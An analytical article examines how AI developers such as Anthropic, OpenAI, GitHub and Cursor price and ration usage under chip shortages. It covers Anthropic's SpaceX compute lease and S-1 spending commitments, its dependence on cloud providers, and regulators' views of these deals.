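The cost is uncertainty, and it falls mostly on small customers. Rob Sanfilippo, an analyst quoted by Foley, warned that credit use depends on factors such as token counts that are difficult to predict and control. A large company can average them out. Suppose that each programmer's monthly spending typically varies by as much as its average, and that one person's spending doesn't depend on another's. For a team of *n* programmers, total spending then varies by:

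typical variation in the total = 100 percent / √*n*

With 200 programmers, that is about 7 percent, which a finance department can accept, but for a freelancer it is 100 percent. Spending limits prevent a large bill, but they can stop the agent in the middle of a task.

Metering probably discourages experiments too, since people pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. At $2.85 per session, an agent that completes one task in three costs $8.55 per success. Beginners are likely to fail more often than experts, so they pay more for each useful result, and they also have the most to learn from trying. But use of agents on GitHub has kept growing under metering. Nadella reported that their credit consumption had more than doubled. Large companies could account for that growth, though, even if many hobbyists had cut back.

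A cheap fallback would remove much of this disadvantage. When Cursor changed its prices, it kept Auto as an unlimited fallback, so customers who had spent their $20 could continue without a larger bill. GitHub removed its fallback. At Haiku's rates, 20 sessions like the one above would cost about $7 without caching and perhaps 70 cents with it. GitHub would still have to limit the fallback, because someone could run agents on it all day, but a modest allowance would cost far less than the flex credits GitHub already gives Pro+ subscribers.

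## How Anthropic rationed Claude, and what changed when it rented more chips

Cursor and GitHub dealt with heavy use by charging for tokens. Anthropic did the same for large companies, but it mostly limited how much individual subscribers could use Claude. It also lowered a default setting and excluded some software from its subscriptions. In May 2026 it rented a whole data centre from SpaceX and relaxed some of these restrictions the same day.

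### Weekly limits for the heaviest users

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to Claude subscriptions, which already had a limit that reset every five hours. One weekly limit covered all models together and another covered Claude Opus 4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025). TechBriefly (2025) reported that subscribers to the $20 Pro plan could expect 40 to 80 hours a week of the cheaper Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, and that those on the $100 and $200 Max plans could buy more usage at API rates.

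Anthropic expected the weekly limits to affect less than 5 percent of subscribers. Its announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), mentioned one user on a $200 plan who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. In an email to subscribers, reproduced in *New Weekly Usage Limits for Claude Code Subscription Users*, Anthropic also complained of shared and resold accounts, and of people who ran Claude day and night, which affected capacity for everyone. Claude Code had had at least seven outages in the previous month. Anthropic therefore had two reasons for the limits from the start. Some customers could cost it a hundred times their monthly fee, which would be a problem even with plenty of chips, and heavy use slowed the service for others, which is a problem only when chips are short.

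The five-hour limit restrains short bursts of intense work, while the weekly limit restrains sustained use (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*).

### Peak hours, lower effort and outside tools

In March 2026 Anthropic tried to move use to quieter times. From March 13 it doubled the five-hour limits outside the weekday hours of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Those hours were noon to 6 p.m. in Britain and 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York. On March 26 Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour limits faster during the same hours. It kept the weekly limits unchanged, and an employee advised people to run large background jobs off-peak, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026). The faster limits affected afternoon work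 in London much more than daytime work in Tokyo.

About 7 percent of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Pro subscribers were the most affected, and only about 2 percent of those on the $200 plan would see a difference, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Some heavy users reported using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. The new rule was probably not the only reason, because a bug in Claude Code's caching was multiplying token use 10 to 20 times during the same period, according to daily.dev. The agent session priced earlier costs ten times as much without caching, so such a bug could quickly use up an allowance.

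Early in 2026, Anthropic had also set Claude Code to medium effort by default, so that it reasoned less and used fewer tokens. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD, wrote in February that Claude Code had become worse since January and that she could no longer trust it with complex engineering. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied that users had complained about token use and that a message in the program had let them opt out, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*. Laurenzo's experience doesn't prove that the default was to blame. Lower effort can be harder to notice than a limit, because customers still get an answer and may not know a better one was available. Customers who raise the setting reach their limits sooner.

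On April 4 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their allowance with software from other companies, starting with OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running AI agents. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that OpenClaw users could still reach Claude through the API or pay for "extra usage". Costs rose as much as 50-fold for some of them, according to The Next Web (2026). The rule depended on which program people used, not how much they used it, so someone who ran OpenClaw for a few minutes a day lost coverage while a heavy user of Claude Code kept it. The rule may have saved computing power, but it also favoured Anthropic's own tools over a competitor's.

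Anthropic announced in May that outside tools would return to its subscriptions with a separate monthly credit (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026). According to Zed, which makes code editors, the credit was to equal the price of the plan ($20, $100 or $200) from June 15, with any further use charged at API rates.

### Enterprise customers pay for every token

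Anthropic's Enterprise plan for large organisations used to cost $200 a month for a Premium seat and $40 for a Standard one, with a usage allowance included. It now costs $20 per person and includes no usage.

The best date for the start of this change is November 2025, though some reports date it as late as May 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Gizmodo the November date. Archived copies of Anthropic's help page show usage-based plans by January, and by February the company was putting all new Enterprise customers on them. The Information reported the change in mid-April, after some customers had noticed it, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* says it was announced in May. These accounts are consistent if Anthropic started with new customers in November and moved existing ones when their contracts renewed, which is how Anthropic's *How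 am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* describes the transition.

Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* that large customers also lost discounts of 10 to 15 percent on API use and must commit to a monthly amount based on Anthropic's estimate of their use. Anthropic's help page, however, describes monthly invoices for actual use. Customers who sign up online buy credits in advance, and when these run out, nobody in the organisation can use Claude until someone buys more. Digital Today reported that the change did not apply to the Team plan, which is for companies with fewer than 150 users.

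In return, Anthropic sets no usage limits on the new Enterprise plan, according to its *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Employers can set a spending limit for each person, and Anthropic shows them how many days of work their employees have lost to those limits. An employer probably knows better than Anthropic whose task is urgent, but it also has to decide how much AI spending each employee's work justifies.

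According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code costs an average of $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, and 90 percent of users stay below $30 a day. In April, Anthropic replaced an earlier estimate of about $6 a day, according to Rojas (2026) in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*. A spokesperson said the company had not changed prices and that the new figure reflected real usage data. Developers were evidently using more tokens or more expensive models. The old estimate may have been out of date for some time, so the cost did not necessarily double in a few weeks.

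Including the $20 seat fee, an employer now pays $170 to $270 a month for the average developer's use, close to the old Premium price. For a developer who uses $30 of tokens a day for 20 days, it pays $620, about three times as much as before. This agrees with an estimate by Fredrik Filipsson, who helps companies negotiate software licences, that heavy users' costs would double or triple (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Switches to Usage-Based Billing for Enterprise Customers*). For an office worker who uses $5 of tokens a month, the employer pays $25 instead of $40.

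### A data centre that SpaceX could not use well

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. The deal would give Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, according to its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on the Pro, Max and Team plans and on older Enterprise plans. It also stopped lowering Claude Code limits at peak hours and raised the API rate limits for its Opus models.

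SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). These problems matter most in training, when a very large number of chips work on one model, and less in answering requests, which a single rack can do. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic meant to use the chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers.

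Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, for a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By June the agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs in two data centres, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which cites SpaceX's prospectus. That works out at about $5.27 per GPU-hour, more than twice the hourly rate for an H100 on a one-year contract in March. Some of the chips were newer and more powerful than the H100, and Anthropic had committed for much less than a year.

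The contract ran for three years, but either company could end it after the first three months by giving 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called it a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. By October, the companies had expanded and amended their agreements several times. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, when SpaceX was due to deliver the last of the capacity. It expected to pay up to $120.5 billion in total over terms extending into 2029. Neither company could give notice to end one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027. Parekh reported in November that Anthropic was returning chips to SpaceX, so the terms may have changed again.

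### What happened to the limits after May

On May 13, Anthropic temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). It extended the increase several times. Vonk reported that with the August 18 extension, Anthropic said it hoped to make the higher limits permanent but warned that strong demand might make capacity tight in the coming weeks.

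Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that from September 14 the weekly limits would be permanently 25 percent above their old level. If the old limit was 100, subscribers had had 150 since May and would now have 125. Anthropic itself described this as a 17 percent reduction from the current level. Reece (2026), who quotes the statement, had to read it several times before realising that it was bad news. paddo (2026) argues in *The Raise That Is a Cut* that after four months customers had come to regard the temporary limit as the product. Because the fee stayed the same, each unit of use now cost 20 percent more for a subscriber who used the whole allowance.

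### How far a shortage of chips explains the limits

The peak-hour reductions are the best evidence that Anthropic was short of chips. Anthropic pays for rented chips around the clock, so if it had only wanted to lose less money on heavy users, it would have had little reason to single out the morning. Its API was also unreliable that spring. In the 90 days to April 8, it was available 98.95 percent of the time, according to figures cited by Tarre, so it was down for about 23 hours. At the 99.99 percent expected of established cloud providers, it would have been down for about 13 minutes.

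Anthropic ended the peak-hour reductions on the day it announced the SpaceX agreement, which is some further evidence that limited capacity was the reason for them. However, the GPUs were due "within the month", so most of them were probably not yet serving customers on May 6. Anthropic may have been willing to run its existing chips closer to their limit because it knew that more were coming. It may also have wanted to please programmers, for whom it was competing with OpenAI, since it announced the changes at its developer conference, as Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* reported. Chips from other cloud contracts may have arrived that spring, and fixing the caching bug would have freed capacity too. The timing therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would have ended the reductions without the SpaceX agreement.

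Doubling a limit also takes much less than twice the computing power. Suppose 93 of 100 subscribers use 2 units each in five hours and the other seven stop at a limit of 10. Together they use 256 units. If the limit rises to 20, the seven can add at most 70 units, or 27 percent. The weekly limits stayed the same for another week, so at first subscribers could mostly use their weekly allowance sooner.

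Anthropic did not relax all its restrictions after it rented the chips:

| Restriction | Began | After May 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly limits in Claude Code | August 2025 | 50% higher from May 13, 25% higher from September 14 |
| Enterprise seats without included use | November 2025 | unchanged |
| Lower limits at peak hours | March 2026 | ended on May 6 |
| No outside tools on subscriptions | April 2026 | return announced, with a separate credit |

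Anthropic loosened its limits on how much people could use at once more than its other restrictions. It kept charging companies for every token, and it wanted to let outside tools return only if their use was metered. More chips let Anthropic handle more requests at once, but they don't make an agent that runs all night cheaper to serve, so cost is probably the main reason for both policies. The shortage may also never have eased enough for Anthropic to reverse them. The warning in August suggests that demand caught up with the new chips within a few months.

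### Codex and the plans at the end of 2026

In the spring, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, offered more use for the money than Claude. Asked why, Heim told Scientific American that OpenAI simply had more compute than Anthropic. But OpenAI was under pressure too. It had begun to close its video generator, Sora, while Codex grew to four million developers a week.

In early April, around the time Anthropic's Enterprise change became widely known, OpenAI moved Codex for business teams to token billing. OpenAI also cut the price of a ChatGPT Business seat from $25 to $20 a month and added Codex-only seats with no usage cap and up to $500 of promotional credit, according to vibecodehq. Both companies were now charging business customers by the token while still selling flat subscriptions to individuals.

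It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's subscriptions were more generous. Openclaweco reported that one person with a $100 plan from each company used $1,200 worth of Claude Code and $980 worth of Codex in a month, at API prices. The plans may have allowed more than that person used. Megalaa and colleagues found that Anthropic's subscriptions offered over five times as much value as OpenAI's, although the impression in the spring had been that OpenAI's were more generous.

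At the end of October OpenAI doubled the Codex allowances on its more expensive individual plans and on Business Premium. A day later Anthropic removed the five-hour limit from its $200 plan, as 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) reported. Anthropic had probably planned the change already, since one day is little time to prepare it, but both companies clearly wanted to keep their heaviest users.

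The $200 plan is now called Ultra, and the $100 plan is called Max. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) reports that Max includes five times as much weekly use as Pro, and Ultra ten times as much, with a separate weekly cap on the Fable models. All three plans therefore cost about the same per unit of weekly use. Pro and Max subscribers still have the five-hour limit, and Anthropic has removed it only for Ultra accounts it has verified, using signs such as their payment history.

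### Who gains from limits and who from higher prices

Heim expects higher prices to resolve the shortage eventually, even though AI companies preferred limits in the spring. An example shows how the choice affects customers. Suppose a provider can supply three hours of agent time. A company values its first hour at $50 and its second at $40, a freelancer values them at $20 and $10, and a student at $5 and $2. The provider can charge $1 an hour and limit each customer to one hour, or it can charge $15 an hour, in which case the company buys two hours, the freelancer buys one and the student buys none.

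| | $1 an hour, limit of one hour | $15 an hour, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company's gain | $49 | $60 |
| Freelancer's gain | $19 | $5 |
| Student's gain | $4 | $0 |
| Provider's revenue | $3 | $45 |
| **Total** | **$75** | **$110** |

The higher price moves one hour from the student to the company, which values it at $35 more than the student does. Measured in money, that is a better use of the hour. But the student's $5 may reflect a small budget more than a lack of need, and the freelancer is worse off because they pay more for the same hour. Most of the benefit goes to the provider. If it spends the extra revenue on more chips, the student may get access again later.

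A provider might still choose limits, even though it earns much less from them in this example. The peak-hour limits affected about 7 percent of users, while a higher subscription price would have affected all of them and given many a reason to try Codex. A company that wants to keep growing may give up some revenue to avoid that. It can also loosen a limit overnight, as Anthropic did in May, without needing to raise prices again in the next shortage.

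Anthropic limited some customers' use and charged others more. It did not reduce allowances at peak hours for customers who paid per token through the API, according to daily.dev. When chips were scarcest, a subscriber on the $20 plan reached the limit sooner, while a company with an API account could keep working and pay for the tokens it used.

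## Anthropic's stock-market filing and the dependence of AI developers on cloud companies

Anthropic rents nearly all its computing power, and outsiders knew the terms mostly from news reports until it filed a Form S-1 on October 26, 2026. A company planning to sell shares to the US public has to describe its finances, contracts and risks in this form. Anthropic added third-quarter results on November 2 and amended the form again on November 10. It priced the shares at $83 on November 18, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

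### Why the totals range from $269 billion to $895 billion

Journalists have added up Anthropic's spending commitments in several ways. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) counts only the minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) does the same but was published a week later, after the minimum for Google had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Kahn reported several larger totals, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes capacity for the years after 2027. The largest figure comes from the November 2 amendment.

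| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $269.4 billion | minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, October filing |
| $276.2 billion | the same minimums, November amendment |
| $389.9 billion | the October minimums plus up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX |
| at least $475 billion | cloud computing from these four and smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute contracts plus an estimated $125–150 billion for Google's TPUs from 2028 to 2031 |
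| up to $750 billion | cloud computing plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | all purchase and lease commitments, November amendment |

An earlier total of $517 billion, in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, predates the filing.

The $567 billion includes the TPUs for 2028 to 2031, which are not counted in the $895 billion. Anthropic leaves them out of its table of obligations because the price depends on delivery and other conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts all such estimated payments at $150 billion to $175 billion. Adding them to the $895 billion would bring the total to roughly $1.05 trillion.

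Anthropic may not have to pay about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That portion depends on conditions, such as a supplier financing a data centre, or belongs to contracts that can be ended. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December, so most of its SpaceX payments through September 2027 must fall outside the $213.8 billion, even though either company can end the SpaceX contracts early.

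The $276.2 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft is the firmest part. Spread evenly over the length of the contracts, it comes to about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic can meet its commitments for now, because $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit even before it sold shares to the public.

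Anthropic will own very little of what the money buys. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

### What a fixed bill does to the profit margin

Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes them the difference, with some exceptions. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that covers capacity Microsoft has not delivered.

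Suppose a developer earns $100, spends $58 on compute and $27 on everything else, and keeps $15. These are roughly Anthropic's proportions in the third quarter, leaving out stock-based pay and charges for donations. Then its customers use 20 percent less:

| | Before | After, take-or-pay | After, paying only for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| Compute | $58 | $58 | $46.40 |
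| Other costs | $27 | $27 | $27 |
| **Profit** | **$15** | **–$5** | **$6.60** |
| **Margin** | **15%** | **–6%** | **8%** |

The same take-or-pay contract is very profitable when use grows. If customers use 20 percent more and the developer has spare chips, the developer makes $35, compared with $23.40 if it pays by use. According to Zinner, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell relative to revenue, from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of it a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity the company had already committed to.

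A price war would hurt the developer under either type of contract. If it cuts its prices by 20 percent and customers use as many tokens as before, it still needs as many chips, so it loses $5 either way. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

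A developer whose customers leave can use the idle chips for research. This would be easy for Anthropic, which already spends several times as much on developing models as on serving customers. But research brings in no revenue straight away, so the developer would still need another way to pay for the chips.

Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave than Anthropic is to leave its cloud providers. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. Kahn reports that at the end of June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services. The minimum Anthropic has committed to pay the three big cloud companies is about 26 times as large.

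### The third-quarter loss and the cost of having too few chips

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed compute it had rented under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute in its multi-year contracts.

Short-term compute cost $5.0 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter. Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before. Most of the short-term capacity probably came from SpaceX, which reported almost exactly $5.0 billion in revenue from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

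If that compute had cost 12 percent less, Anthropic would have made no loss. It would also have made a profit without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. The loss is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic sells its models too cheaply. It is stronger evidence of how hard it is to order the right number of chips years ahead. A developer that orders too few has to rent the rest at a high price, and one that orders too many pays for chips its customers don't need.

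### Whether commitments lead to metered pricing

A developer with large fixed bills can still charge a flat fee instead of charging for every token. Anthropic is in much the same position as the H100 owner described earlier. Once it owes the money for a chip, selling spare capacity cheaply, even for a flat fee, is better than leaving the chip idle. Subscriptions also suit fixed bills better in one respect, because subscribers pay the same until they cancel, while metered revenue falls as soon as customers use less.

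Metering is more useful when all the chips are busy, as Anthropic's seem to have been for much of 2026.

The dates also make it unlikely that the commitments originally caused the move to metered pricing. Anthropic began moving large companies to metered plans in November 2025, the same month it signed with Microsoft, but it signed the much larger contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026. It may have expected those contracts, but the cost of serving its heaviest users already gave it a good reason to meter.

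The commitments have more clearly encouraged Anthropic to ask for guaranteed spending. Kahn reports that it increasingly offers companies cheaper tokens if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. Those customers take on some of Anthropic's risk. A bank can probably predict its use well enough to sign, but a start-up that may not exist in three years will usually have to pay the full price.

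Anthropic could also cut its metered prices a long way before an extra request lost it money. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, nearly seven times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. A rival with a cheaper model might force it to lower its prices. The gap between revenue and serving costs doesn't prove market power, because Anthropic also has to pay for research and staff.

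### Supplier, shareholder, reseller and rival

Anthropic wrote in the filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as quoted by Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*. They also supply most of its long-term cloud capacity. Nvidia has fewer roles:

| Company | Anthropic's minimum spending | Investment in Anthropic | Sells Claude | Has rival models |
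|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion to 2033 | about 14% of shares | yes | yes |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion to 2036 | nearly 15% of shares | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion to 2033 | up to $5 billion | yes | yes |
| Nvidia | none directly | up to $10 billion | no | no frontier model |

The cloud companies decide who gets new chips first. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might "prioritize their own compute needs", and that what they learn about its business "could inform their competitive strategies". A supplier that receives an order for capacity two years ahead can estimate how fast Anthropic expects to grow, which is useful if the supplier is also planning its own models. Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, which would save it money but still leave it short of chips.

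Amazon and Google have less formal power as shareholders than their stakes suggest. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can choose a majority of the board. Amazon and Google therefore can't use their shares to replace Anthropic's management.

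Google and Amazon have more influence through money they have promised but not yet paid. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, and it can defer some of this if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon offered up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each tied to a milestone for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to expand with Amazon even when another supplier's chips might suit it better.

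Owning a stake in a rival also slightly reduces a company's incentive to compete with it. If Amazon's own models win a customer who would have brought Anthropic $1 of profit, Amazon loses about 15 cents through its shares. But Amazon would also lose a lot if it left Anthropic short of chips. It valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings and found that this was more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon.

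About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic pays these companies a fee for the sales. Each company can promote its own models to the same customers or ask for a higher fee, though Anthropic has bargaining power because all three sell Claude.

That choice is less useful to a customer that can't easily change clouds. *The real winners of the AI Race*, by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates corporations, gives the example of the European Parliament. The EU institutions had a cloud contract with Amazon, so the Parliament chose Claude for its historical archives from among the models on Amazon's service. This excluded developers whose models Amazon didn't offer, however good those models were.

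Google competes with Anthropic and can run its Gemini models on its own TPUs at cost, while Anthropic pays Google's price for the same type of chip. Anthropic therefore faces the same margin squeeze from its supplier that Cursor faced as a buyer of Claude. Google charges a quarter as much for input to Gemini 4 Argon as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5.2. The gap is consistent with a cost advantage from owning the chips, but Argon itself may be cheaper to run, or Google may be accepting a lower profit to win customers.

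### Anthropic's attempt to rely less on the clouds

Anthropic has written software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it manages them all as one pool. It is also building up an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, in which other companies provide the buildings and power, and Anthropic leases the chips for its own use instead of buying a cloud service. It expects this to be cheaper in the long run and to replace some of its short-term compute.

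Broadcom is the main partner, with $161.2 billion of equipment leases. It has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt every quarter rather than paid in cash, so $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years.

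Leasing from Broadcom gives Anthropic more control over the machines than renting from a cloud company. But the leased chips are presumably TPUs, which Broadcom develops with Google, so Anthropic would still depend on Google's designs and TSMC's factories.

### OpenAI's suppliers and investors

OpenAI started out much more dependent on one company. Microsoft provided OpenAI's computing power in exchange for the exclusive right to sell access to GPT models through its cloud, and the original agreement barred OpenAI from using other clouds, according to SOMO. The companies later agreed that OpenAI could use another cloud if Microsoft turned down the work. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up this right of first refusal. It kept a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, which agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

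OpenAI has since spread its orders across several cloud companies. Press reports in September 2025 put its contract with Oracle at $300 billion over about five years. In November 2025 it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In February 2026 it expanded that contract by $100 billion, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon therefore has large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main competitors in the market.

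Chip sellers have also invested in their buyers. In September 2025, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, but in February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion. AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, as OpenAI buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. AMD is also investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside an order for 2 gigawatts of chips, according to Forkast.

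These investments can work like hidden discounts. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips. At a gross margin of 75 percent, the chips cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. If Nvidia couldn't have sold them to anyone else, it has bought $10 billion worth of shares for $2.5 billion. In a shortage, another customer would have paid $10 billion for the chips, so the shares effectively cost Nvidia the full $10 billion. It may still prefer the deal, because a developer that has built its systems around Nvidia's chips is less likely to switch to AMD's or Google's.

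The developer gets scarce chips without first raising all the money. A rival willing to pay the same price in cash may have to wait.

### What competition authorities have found

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the developers had agreed to spend a large share of the money invested in them on the investors' cloud services. The investors had also gained consultation rights, some exclusive rights, and access to confidential technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, and for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Anthropic's filing, made almost two years later, describes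 several of the same features, with much larger sums.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three relationships and decided that it could not investigate any of them as mergers. In 2024 it found that Anthropic's UK business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify, and that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of it. The authority therefore did not assess whether the deals harmed competition. Anthropic's UK business may now be large enough for a new investment to qualify, since the company's worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

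Authorities have looked more closely at cloud computing itself. According to SOMO, the UK authority found that the big cloud companies see AI models as a way to attract customers and sell them other services. The French authority described how free credits and high costs of leaving keep customers with one cloud. In July 2025 the UK authority recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether their cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The FTC began a broad inquiry in late 2024 into Microsoft that includes its cloud and AI businesses.

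Rules that make it easier to leave a cloud would help a company that wants to buy a model its current cloud doesn't offer. They would do much less for Anthropic, which would still owe Amazon its minimum until 2036. To change that, an authority would have to examine the contracts between cloud companies and developers, including the investments tied to them. SOMO wants regulators to do this and to consider separating the cloud business from the rest of these companies. No authority had intervened when SOMO wrote in mid-2025.

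### The case for the deals

A strong defence of the cloud companies is that their money helped create competitors to their own models. Google invested billions in Anthropic, which now competes directly with Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI have since cut prices to compete with each other, and customers have benefited. Without such investors, Anthropic would have needed someone else to pay for its chips years before it had much revenue, and few other companies had both the chips and the money.

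Developers also have more suppliers than they used to. SOMO found in 2025 that 10 of the 12 most valuable AI start-ups relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing power and that nine sold their models through those companies. These figures count a start-up that uses three clouds the same as one that can use only one, so they show how common the relationships are but not how dependent each start-up is.

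Anthropic still can't switch freely between its suppliers. If Google offers it cheaper chips in 2029, Anthropic can move work there from Amazon but must still pay Amazon's minimum. The suppliers compete hard for Anthropic's business before it signs, but much less afterwards. A new developer can't copy Anthropic's approach today because no supplier would accept a promise to spend $100 billion from a company with hardly any revenue.

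Smaller cloud companies are the least certain part of Anthropic's supply, though they could offer more choice. Anthropic's commitment to Nscale is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue each year, and $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda fails to lease a building. Anthropic warned that if such partners can't borrow enough, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Anthropic would then probably have to ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft for more chips while other developers were doing the same.

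## What frontier models cost a student, a small firm, a university lab and an AI company's own researcher

Anthropic can bargain with Amazon and Google over price, but most people who use AI choose from a list of plans. OpenAI's plans range from free to $500 a month, so they are a good example of what different budgets buy.

Free ChatGPT has had unlimited text messages since August 2026, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *ChatGPT*. It runs on Luna, OpenAI's fastest and cheapest type of model. Medina (2026), in *ChatGPT gratis*, a guide for Mexican readers, adds that allowances for files, images and voice run out quickly. Free users can also paste in only about 12 pages of text at a time, compared with about 40 on Go and Plus, the two cheapest paid plans. Go costs $8 a month in the United States and uses the same model as the free plan. Plus, at $20 a month, is the cheapest plan with models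 that reason longer.

OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists Pro plans above Plus at $100, $200 and $500. They include GPT-6 Pro, a stronger model that Plus subscribers can't choose. A small firm can get GPT-6 Pro for less, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* also lists it for the Business plan. A Business seat costs $20 to $25 a month with a minimum of two seats, according to the software company Lindy. The $200 Pro plan allows much more use than the Business plan.

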